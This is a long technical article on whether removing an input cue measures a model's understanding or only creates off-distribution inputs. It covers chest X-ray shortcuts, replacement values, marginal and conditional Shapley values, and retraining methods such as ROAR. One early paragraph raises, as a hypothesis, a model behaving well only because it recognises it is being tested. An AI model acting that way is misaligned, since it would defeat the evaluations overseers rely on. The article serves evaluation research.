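# Does removing an input cue test a model's understanding, or only create off-distribution inputs?

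## What a cue-removal test is and how its result can be read

A cue-removal test compares a machine-learning model's behaviour on an input with its behaviour on the same input after an evaluator has removed a cue. A cue is any part or property of an input that could influence the model's answer, whether or not it should, such as a word in a question or a caption in the corner of a photograph. The stripped input is what remains, such as the photograph with the caption cropped out. Evaluators run these tests on image classifiers, language models and medical software, and they usually take a drop in the score as evidence that the model depended on the cue, or that it never understood the task without it.

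*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind cue removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. The paper counts 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models that use this reasoning. A famous application is the case of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to have learned to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he could not answer when he could not see a human face, because he had been reading facial expressions. Mill's method works here because a blocked view is still a fairly ordinary situation for a horse, but it is much less clear that a partly blacked-out input is ordinary for a neural network.

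The question matters for safety testing because evaluators now remove signs of a test from a model's prompt, or suppress its evaluation awareness (its recognition that it is being tested), and compare its behavior before and after. If the model behaves worse afterward, it may have behaved well earlier only because it detected the test, or the change itself may have disrupted it. A developer would respond very differently to these two explanations.

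### An X-ray classifier and a metal token

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Technicians often place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between sites. A network trained to identify the hospital learned to detect the token. Because the pneumonia rates differed so much, a network trained to detect pneumonia could predict the labels fairly well by identifying the hospital.

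A network can do that because of how developers train it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights; the one in this study had about seven million. In training, a program feeds the network labelled examples and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce its errors. Developers often first pretrain a network on a large general collection, such as the photographs of ImageNet, and then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on the smaller collection for the task at hand. This procedure can teach the network to use any pattern that lowers its error on the training images, whether that pattern is in the lungs or the token.

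Developers hold back some examples as a test set, and the trained network's performance is its score on them. Zech and colleagues measured performance as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the test set from the two training hospitals.

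The training distribution is the population from which the training examples come. Here, that is frontal chest X-rays from two hospitals, with their particular tokens, scanners and patients. An input unlike those in that population is off-distribution. For example, a chest X-ray with a flat grey square in the corner is off-distribution if no training image had one.

Internal states can be off-distribution too. Between the input and the answer, a network computes intermediate numbers, its activations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write the activation of unit *j* as

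a_j = ρ(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j)

Each unit takes a weighted sum of its input activations, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. Training tunes the weights to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. A strange input can produce combinations of activations that the later layers never received in training, and there is little reason to expect those layers to produce sensible output.

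### Three causes of the same fall

Suppose an evaluator covers the token with a grey square in every test image, which Zech and colleagues did not do, and the AUC drops from 0.93 to 0.85. The drop has three possible explanations, and all three can be partly true at once.

One is lost information, which means the answer can no longer be worked out as well from what remains. In this collection, the patient's hospital was evidence about pneumonia, and even a perfect reader of X-rays would do better by knowing it when the lungs are ambiguous. An experiment by Zech and colleagues gives a sense of how much it helped. When they assembled training and test sets in which both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, so that the hospital was uninformative, the AUC was 0.739. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 (and the AUC in Indiana fell from 0.732 to 0.641).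 If the grey square erased every trace of the hospital, any model would lose some of that advantage.

Hiding the token probably would not remove every trace of the hospital. The network trained to name the hospital correctly identified it in more than 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions each pointed to the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Units late in a network draw on wide areas of the image, including the token, which weakens the regional evidence. Still, it suggests that a network could identify the hospital with the token hidden.

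A second explanation is reliance, the extent to which this trained model's output depends on the cue. The picture may still contain the evidence, but this model may have learned to get it from the token. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a clear example in a standard photo collection, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. They compared two highly accurate classifiers, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector model, which is an older kind of classifier that uses statistics of local image features. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's "horse" score fell significantly, while the neural network's hardly changed.

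The neural network still recognised the horse in the photograph without the tag, so the Fisher vector model's failure was not due to lost information. This does not quite rule out that the edit itself caused the failure, since an edit can be harmless to one model and not to another. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse", which is hard to explain unless the model treated the tag itself as evidence of a horse.

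The remaining explanation is disturbance, meaning that the grey square itself changes the output, whatever it covers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and found that the answers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, drifted towards "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle". Black squares make a photograph look a bit like a crossword. The answers flipped quickly even when the least relevant regions were removed first, although neither lost information nor reliance would predict much change in that case. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, a systematic distortion of the output caused by how an evaluator removes features.

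Covering a hospital marking on an X-ray can also introduce a new cue. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an attention head, a component that determines how much weight a network gives to each part of an image. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, this head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text. Covering the text with flat grey drew more attention to the corner because the grey patch stood out. Filling the area with realistic tissue texture instead lowered the attention there in 158 of the 200 images. These results measure attention and do not show that the grey patch changes a model's diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in a classifier trained on X-rays, the diagnosis changed in 5% of images, about equally often whether or not the head had favoured the corner.

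Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, put the general problem this way. Machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and removal breaks the assumption. From the fall alone, one cannot tell whether the removed features were informative or the change of distribution did the harm. (Their remedy, ROAR, trains a new model on stripped inputs.)

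The mixture can differ a lot between models given the same test. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models yes-or-no questions about X-rays on which radiologists had marked the finding, then blacked out the marked region. This changed 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. A black patch of the same size in a far corner changed 3.0% for Gemma and 9.8% for Qwen. Hiding the finding therefore changed about ten times as many answers as hiding a corner for Gemma, but less than twice as many for Qwen. Disturbance could explain a large part of Qwen's changed answers.

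Comparing images that have the cue with images that never had it avoids the patch, but the two sets may also differ in how much other evidence they contain. Chest drains are an example. A drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so seeing one on an X-ray strongly suggests the diagnosis. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a classifier scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. None of these images were edited to remove a drain, but the two sets show different patients, and those without a drain may have smaller collapses that are harder to see.

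### Three questions behind the test

Even an evaluator who knew why a model's score fell would have to decide what the fall is evidence about. People use removal tests to ask what information the data contain, what this model uses, and what this model could do. The last question is about capability, which is what a model can do under suitable conditions, as opposed to its performance on one test. For example, a student who knows the material but misreads the exam instructions has the capability but performs poorly.

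A made-up case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that the token and the overall brightness of an X-ray each reveal the hospital perfectly, and that a classifier happens to use the token. An evaluator hides the token without disturbing anything else, and the score falls. This classifier relied heavily on the token, even though the token was redundant in the data. A new model trained without it would use brightness and score just as well. The test leaves open whether this classifier could do the same, since a little fine-tuning might or might not switch it to brightness.

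Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give the question about use an exact form. For a model *f* and a variable of interest, they define model reliance as

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

A model's reliance on a variable can be measured as a ratio of two expected errors. The denominator is the model's expected error on ordinary data. The numerator is its expected error when each case receives the variable's value from another, randomly chosen case, which keeps the variable's usual range of values but makes it uninformative. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the error. The ratio is deliberately defined for one fixed model. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different variables. They also point out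 that the common procedure of training a second model without the variable and comparing errors does not measure how much either model relies on it, because that comparison describes the training method and the data.

Scrambling can also create unfamiliar inputs, such as one hospital's token on another hospital's scan, a combination that never occurs. Researchers who work on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features of an input, have argued for years about whether to use such inputs. One version of the method sets a feature to a chosen value and records how the prediction changes. Another computes the expected prediction given only the observed features, and so respects how features occur together in real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the first version for almost all uses because the second confuses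 association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the first evaluates the model at points real data never reach. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. A model's response to an impossible input is still a fact about the model, but it is of little use for learning about pneumonia.

*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that raises all three questions with one set of X-rays. Separate copies of a network were trained on full images, on images showing only the lungs, and on images with the lungs blacked out. Each copy was then tested on all three kinds of image. In diagnosing effusion (fluid around the lungs), the network trained on full images scored near or below chance on lung-only images. Networks trained and tested on the same kind of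 masked image scored between 0.85 and 0.93.

Lungs-only images contain plenty of information about effusion. The full-image network's low score on them suggests that it relied on something outside the lungs, as does its better score on images with the lungs removed. Sourget and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of spurious correlations. Effusion calls for particular caution, though, because the fluid collects around the lungs and can remain visible when they are removed. The masking may also have spoiled features at the edge of the lungs, and scores rose considerably when the visible area was a rectangle that included some of the surroundings. The good scores on lungs-only images came from other networks with different weights, so they show that the architecture can learn to find effusion in the lungs alone, but not whether the full-image network had learned any of this.

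Performance on a stripped input can also depend on a model's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues gave three models a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray, the models either declined to answer questions about a finding or answered "No". They therefore kept exactly those correct answers that had originally been "No". When there was no image, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of these questions, which is sensible but adds nothing to a count of correct answers.

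The description of a result can also move from a claim about performance to a claim about capability. In a figure caption, Lapuschkin and colleagues write that removing the source tag "removes the ability to classify the picture as a horse". But their own analysis found that the Fisher vector model used several strategies for recognising horses, including detecting a horse and rider, and most horse pictures in the collection had no tag.

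## What is put in place of a removed cue

Most models cannot accept an input with missing values. A classifier built for images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a number for every pixel, so an evaluator who removes the hospital's marker from an X-ray has to fill those pixels with other numbers, called replacement values. None of the usual choices is neutral, because each adds a pattern of its own or leaves part of the cue behind.

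Removed parts of an image are often replaced with black, because values near zero are thought to mean little to a model. But black has a meaning in many pictures. On an X-ray, for example, it shows air. Jain and colleagues also consider the choice arbitrary when only part of the image is black, or when the network adds a constant at each unit. They got much the same results with the dataset's average colour, with one random colour per image and with a random colour for every pixel. Blurring caused fewer problems, but they could still roughly tell what an entirely blurred photograph showed, and a model may be able to as well.

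Text offers more ways to remove a cue. A language model splits text into tokens, which here means words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. An evaluator can set those numbers to zero or swap the word for a special mask token that marks a blank. The evaluator can also cut the word out and close the gap, or leave it in place and hide it from attention, the operation that combines information across tokens. Cutting the word out shifts the position numbers of later words, while hiding it leaves them unchanged. Finally, the evaluator can use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible words and average the answers over several versions.

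Removing a cue can leave an input that looks natural but isn't neutral, because its meaning has changed. For example, cutting "not" out of "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary English sentence that gives the opposite opinion of the film.

### Two meanings of "missing"

An evaluator who samples a substitute has to decide which distribution to sample from. Suppose a model *f* receives an input *x*, and the evaluator keeps the features in a set S and removes the rest, R. One option is to draw the removed features from their overall distribution, ignoring the values that remain:

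v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The other is to draw them from their distribution among cases that share the remaining values:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Statisticians call the first a marginal expectation and the second a conditional expectation. The two are equal when the features are independent, but cues in real data rarely are.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through an example with two yes-or-no features that fits the earlier made-up classifier, which uses the marker and ignores the equally informative brightness. Say that half the X-rays come from hospital A, where both features have the value 1, and half from hospital B, where both are 0. The model outputs the value of the marker. For an X-ray from hospital A, the two definitions give these outputs:

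| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and brightness | 1 | 1 |
| Marker only | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two definitions give different results when only brightness remains. The marginal version fills in a marker value at random, so the output averages 0.5. The conditional version fills in a value taken from bright X-rays. These all have a marker value of 1, so the marker is put back. A removal test that used the conditional version would show no fall in the output, although the marker is the only input this model uses.

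The conditional and marginal definitions also give different Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the features could be revealed. Under the conditional definition, brightness adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after the marker, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the same as the marker's, even though the model never uses brightness. Under the marginal definition, the marker gets 0.5 and brightness gets 0.

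Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version because of this confusion of association with causation. The inputs of an algorithm cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the hospital. To find out what one input contributes, an evaluator sets it by hand and lets the others vary as they normally do. Typing in a different marker does not change how bright the film was, so the evaluator has no reason to adjust the brightness to match. Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where the true contribution of each feature is known, and the marginal version came closer. But linear models are an easy case for the marginal version, because they behave just as predictably on combinations of features that never occur.

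A neural network may not. A second model could compute 4 × brightness − 3 × marker and give the same output as the first model on every real X-ray. If we keep the brightness at 1 and draw the marker at random, half the time we get a bright X-ray with hospital B's marker, and the output is 4. Removing the marker then appears to raise the average output from 1 to 2.5, but the increase comes entirely from an input that neither hospital ever produces. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives a real example from census records, where the marginal version can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband".

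Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version on these grounds in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. In one experiment they generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 1% of the cases, the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the other fifteen. A detector classified every case correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank the first five features highest. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Splicing together values from different cases had created new outliers, which the detector reacted to. The conditional values made far fewer errors.

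In their other main experiment, Frye and colleagues took a classifier that predicts income from census data and trained it further with a penalty for reacting to the field that records a person's sex. The new classifier made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but the marginal Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional value hardly changed. They regard this retraining as a way to hide a model's dependence on sex. Janzing and colleagues' reasoning would imply that the new classifier no longer uses the field and gets equivalent information from other fields.

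Both descriptions are accurate. Someone checking for discrimination would want the conditional result, because the two classifiers treat people almost identically. The marginal result is closer to what an evaluator measuring reliance wants to know, but only if the model behaves sensibly on the mixed inputs.

The conditional version also tends to measure properties of the data. Frye and colleagues show that for a perfect model it reduces to the probability of the label given the remaining features. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 models, one for every subset of ten features. The accuracy that each feature added across those models agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten.

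That survey was simple enough that researchers could look up real people who matched on the remaining answers. Images require a second model, trained either to supply the conditional distribution or to estimate the average output directly, and its errors affect the result. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third definition, which uses a diagram of how the features cause one another to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. Evaluators of images or free text rarely have such a diagram.

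### Black squares and dropped tokens

A black square comes from neither distribution, because its value is the same whatever the cue or its surroundings. Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer to compare it with a kind of removal that needs no replacement value. This type of network cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a token and records its position. It then processes the tokens as a set, which can be any size, so an evaluator can remove a region by dropping its tokens.

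They blacked out squares for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. With a quarter of the image gone, ResNet-50's changed answers were mostly unrelated to its original ones, while ViT-S tended to switch to something related. For a photograph of a flatworm, for example, ResNet-50 answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" depending on which squares were black, while ViT-S answered "flatworm" or "sea slug". ViT-S also didn't drift towards a few classes as ResNet-50 did. With a random half of each image gone, its answers stayed spread about evenly over all the classes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples, in which ResNet-50, shown partly masked images, took a panda for a soccer ball and a hen for a spotlight.

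The choice of colour can also change which cues an evaluator finds. LIME masks regions of an image in many combinations to estimate how much each region matters to the model's answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight masking colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed hardly more than random rankings would. An evaluator using green and one using magenta could therefore report quite different cues for the same model and photograph.

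ViT-S's advantage over ResNet-50 comes partly from its architecture and partly from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S as well, it still did much better than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens instead improved its results further. They also retrained both networks on images with half the squares removed. Retraining changed ResNet-50's behaviour on images with parts removed considerably and ViT-S's very little, which suggests that ViT-S could already cope with missing tokens.

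Kang and colleagues rely on this finding in a test for spurious cues. They drop one of the 196 tokens at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. In their view, this keeps the input within the model's "natural input space" and isolates the effect of the lost information. That is plausible for one token out of 196, but less certain for large removals or for models fine-tuned on narrower data, as results from medical imaging suggest.

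### Correcting the output afterwards

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. It also found the tumour when they showed it only part of the relevant region. When they blacked out irrelevant regions, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, blacking out squares pushed the answers towards "healthy".

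They measure this bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on stripped inputs (q) and on intact ones (p):

bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

The sum is over the possible answers *c*, and it is zero when the frequencies match. If a classifier outputs "tumour" for 60% of intact scans and 20% of stripped ones, the bias is about 0.33.

Their method, MCal, leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output. A classifier produces a score for each answer, called a logit, and picks the highest. MCal takes the list of logits *z* for a stripped input and replaces it with

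R(z) = Wz + b

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a list of constants. A short training run chooses both so that the corrected answer on a stripped input matches, as often as possible, the model's own answer on the intact input. The training problem is convex, which means that it has no inferior solutions to get stuck in. Because the bias grows with the amount removed, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each fraction, such as one-sixteenth or two-sixteenths of the image.

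On one of the three collections of medical images, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling the gaps with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097, and modifying the vision transformer to ignore the missing squares, as Jain and colleagues did, reduced it only to 0.150. Retraining the model on inputs with parts removed worked better than MCal on the brain scans, but MCal often did better elsewhere. For tables of patient data, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, has built-in support for missing values, but using that support made the bias worse on two datasets. Being able to represent missing inputs may not help much if the model saw none in training.

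MCal cannot recover evidence that the network lost before the output. If black squares cause a tumour scan and a healthy scan to produce the same logits, the corrected logits will also be the same. The method also needs logits, which companies that sell access to language models do not always provide, and it can overfit when there are many possible answers.

More basically, the measure counts some changes that are not distortions and misses some that are. Suppose that 60% of patients have a tumour and the evaluator blacks out the entire scan. The best guess is then "tumour" every time, which gives a bias of 0.51, higher than that of the distorted classifier above. A classifier that wrongly changed ten scans to "healthy" and ten others to "tumour" would have a bias of zero. MCal's training has a related problem because it aims for the original answer even when the removed region held the only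 evidence for it. The correction therefore mixes the effect of black squares with the effect of lost information.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five of the options for text. They fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. The removed tokens were the same for each method, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from the method.

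Hiding tokens from attention and using the mask token worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and task. The mask token's success with BERT is unsurprising, because BERT was pretrained to guess the words behind that token. For BERT on film reviews, setting a token's numbers to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same task, cutting tokens out was up to 4.72 points worse than hiding them. Some of that gap may come from lost information, since cutting also removes any trace of where the missing words were.

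The fifth method averaged the model's answers over substitutes written by a generative model, which approximates the conditional version of "missing". It should have produced the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This may be because a generator that sees only a fifth of a review can easily write a review with the opposite verdict.

But the comparison was not quite fair to the generative method. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed tokens in ten random ways per text and took the majority answer. For the generative method, they used only one version per text because it was so slow. If each of ten versions keeps a random 20% of the tokens, together they reveal about 89% of them. A single version reveals only 20%, which could explain a good part of the generative method's deficit.

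Their remedy is to train the model on stripped inputs as well. During fine-tuning, they added to each batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This improved accuracy on stripped inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacement methods. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of about 0.7 points over six datasets. On SNLI, it fell from 85.8% to 85.1%. Unlike ROAR, which trains separate models for the measurement, this method produces one model that can be used for both the task and the measurement.

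Training on stripped inputs also changed the results of removal tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, removing between 5% and 50% of the passage. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points in the ordinary models and 31.6 points in those trained on stripped inputs. Much of the larger fall probably came from the ordinary models' unfamiliarity with gaps. However, the extra training may also have taught the other models to spread their reliance over more words, since a model that often sees only a tenth of a passage has to use whatever is left. Hase and colleagues hold that, for a single trained model, the cause of a fall is unambiguous.

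Only people who can train the model can use the remedy. An outside evaluator of a finished language model has to work with the way the model already responds to gaps.

### Deleted text and current language models

Today's language models can sometimes handle missing text well, as one might expect from their training on enormous amounts of messy text. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports an experiment that deleted increasing amounts of text from programming tasks. Success rates hardly changed until at least 80% of the words were gone, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash they rose by 2 to 4 percentage points before that point.

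In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but deleting the single token "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy to about 0%. On another question, which the model usually got wrong, deleting any one of many different tokens raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The paper interprets the drops as a sign that the model relies heavily on specific tokens. But deleting a token cannot add information to a question, so the improvements must come from some other effect of the edit, and the same effect could cause some of the drops. Deleting "hard" also leaves the odd fragment "-working".

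*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting articles, other common function words or punctuation consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and especially on BABILong, which requires finding facts in a long text. Most of these deletions would remove little meaning for a reader.

A model that has seen a published test could fill in gaps from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for this in eight large language models by removing all the nouns from test questions or shuffling the words. They found no link between a model's exposure to a test and its robustness to these changes, and they checked the result with 368 new questions that no model could have seen. They attribute the robustness to shortcuts, many based on function words, in the familiar tests. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on the test as well as on the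 model and the method of removal.

*ICE* (2026) evaluates explanations by removing the words they rank as important and comparing the effect with a random baseline. Scores differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on whether the test deleted the words or replaced them with other text. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the explanations did worse than the baseline. Replacement has a weakness too, since the new text may contain some of the same evidence as the old. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing results only when they use the same removal method.

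When removing text, an evaluator also has to decide whether to mark the gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025) finds that language models are poor at identifying the deleted parts of a document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studies models that check clinical notes for errors, explains that attention compares tokens with one another, and a deleted passage leaves no token to compare. Putting placeholders where the text used to be recovers much of the lost performance. This does not help a model that checks notes, because whoever inserted the placeholders would already have to know what was missing. An evaluator running a removal test does know what was removed, and can either leave the deletion unmarked, in which case the model may not detect it, or insert a placeholder, which reveals that something is gone.

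## Retraining the model on stripped inputs

Filling a gap with grey, noise or plausible text changes the input but not the model. Hooker and colleagues instead train a new network on images with grey holes, so that such images are no longer off-distribution. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), tests importance estimators, which score each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a network's answer. The scores for one image make up an importance map. The same logic applies to a cue that an evaluator picks by hand, such as the metal token on an X-ray.

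### The argument for retraining

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, so researchers check an importance map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far accuracy falls.
2. Images with holes are off-distribution for a network trained on whole images, so the fall may come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar holes.
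3. A replacement value such as grey is uninformative only to a network that has learned in training to treat it that way.
4. A new network that trains on images with the same kind of holes has had the chance to learn this.

If the retrained network is less accurate than the original, removing the inputs probably took away information it needed. Hooker and colleagues also draw a conclusion about the original network. If accuracy drops, they think it "very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model". If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original network didn't use those inputs or other inputs carry the same information.

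The four premises are about what the images contain, so they do not support that extra step by themselves. The step also requires the original and retrained networks to use much the same information.

### Procedure and results

To run ROAR, an evaluator first trains a network on ordinary images and uses the importance estimator being tested to rank the pixels in every training and test image. The evaluator then replaces the top-ranked pixels in each image, say the top 10%, with the average colour. A new network with random starting weights learns from the modified training images, and its accuracy on the modified test images is the estimator's score, with lower accuracy being better. The evaluator repeats the replacement and retraining with larger fractions of the pixels, and trains several networks for each fraction because training has a random element.

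Hooker and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on stripped photographs from ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They tested 18 estimators at five levels of removal, from 10% to 90%, and trained five networks for each combination. They also ran a version that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. In total, they made 540 modified datasets and trained 2,700 networks. For comparison, they included two rankings that don't use the network, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

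ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell to about 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a random tenth of them still shows most of what is in the picture.

The original network thus lost about 76 percentage points of accuracy, and retraining recovered all but about 13. Hooker and colleagues attribute the other 63 points of the loss to the modification itself. But some of those points could reflect reliance, because the original network may have depended on fine detail that random removal destroys, and the retrained ones may have learned to manage with coarse shapes.

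The results for the estimators were surprising. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on ImageNet for some of them.

| Ranking used to remove pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
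| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients averages this along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop modifies how the gradient passes back through the network. All three methods are widely used and seemed to work without retraining. With retraining, they did worse than random rankings on all three datasets, except that Guided Backprop did slightly better than random when 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

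### A dataset with four informative features

To show that retraining gives the right answer, Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which they knew which features were informative. Each case has 16 features, generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The lists *a* and *d* each hold 16 fixed numbers, and *a* is zero after the first four, so only four features contain anything about *z*. The numbers *z* and *η* are drawn afresh for each case, and *ε* adds a little separate noise to every feature.

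They fitted a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Then they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones. They concluded that testing without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

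But the fitted model does use the twelve features. All 16 features of a case contain the same noise value *η*, scaled by *d*, and this noise is much larger than the signal. The model can therefore use the twelve features to work out how much noise to subtract from the other four. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest case, in which one feature is the label plus noise, the other is the noise alone, and the best weights are 1 and −1. Three of the four people who devised ROAR co-wrote that paper.

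For the 16-feature data, the least-squares weights are proportional to

w = a − d·(d·a)/(|d|² + 0.01)

where d·a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |d|² is the same operation applied to *d* and itself. For any of the twelve features, *a* is zero and the weight is −d_j·(d·a)/(|d|² + 0.01). This is zero only if d·a or that feature's own entry in *d* is zero, which practically never happens with randomly drawn numbers.

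Suppose *a* is 1 for the first four features, and *d* is 2, 0, 2, 0 for those four and 1 for each of the other twelve. Then d·a is 4 and |d|² is 20, which gives these results:

| Model and input | Weights on the first four | Weight on each of the twelve | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all features | 0.6, 1, 0.6, 1 | −0.2 | 84% |
| Original model, twelve set to their mean of 0 | 0.6, 1, 0.6, 1 | −0.2 | 54% |
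| New model, first four features only | 0, 1, 0, 1 | none | 80% |

In the original model, the first and third features together contribute 2.4η to the sum and the twelve contribute −2.4η, so the noise cancels and a signal of 0.32z remains. Setting the twelve to zero leaves the 2.4η of noise uncancelled, and it swamps the signal. The new model avoids this noise by ignoring the first and third features.

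Accuracy falls from 84% to 54% because the model has lost terms it needs, not because it reacts strangely to an unfamiliar input. The model is linear, so it does the same arithmetic on every input. Fisher and colleagues' measure of model reliance, which scrambles features between cases, also indicates that the model relies on the twelve features. Scrambling them together raises the error from about 16% to 47%, a ratio of 2.9. The "worst possible" ranking is the worst guide to which features contain information about the label, but it is much less bad as a guide to which features this model uses. Retraining hides that by producing a model that no longer needs the twelve.

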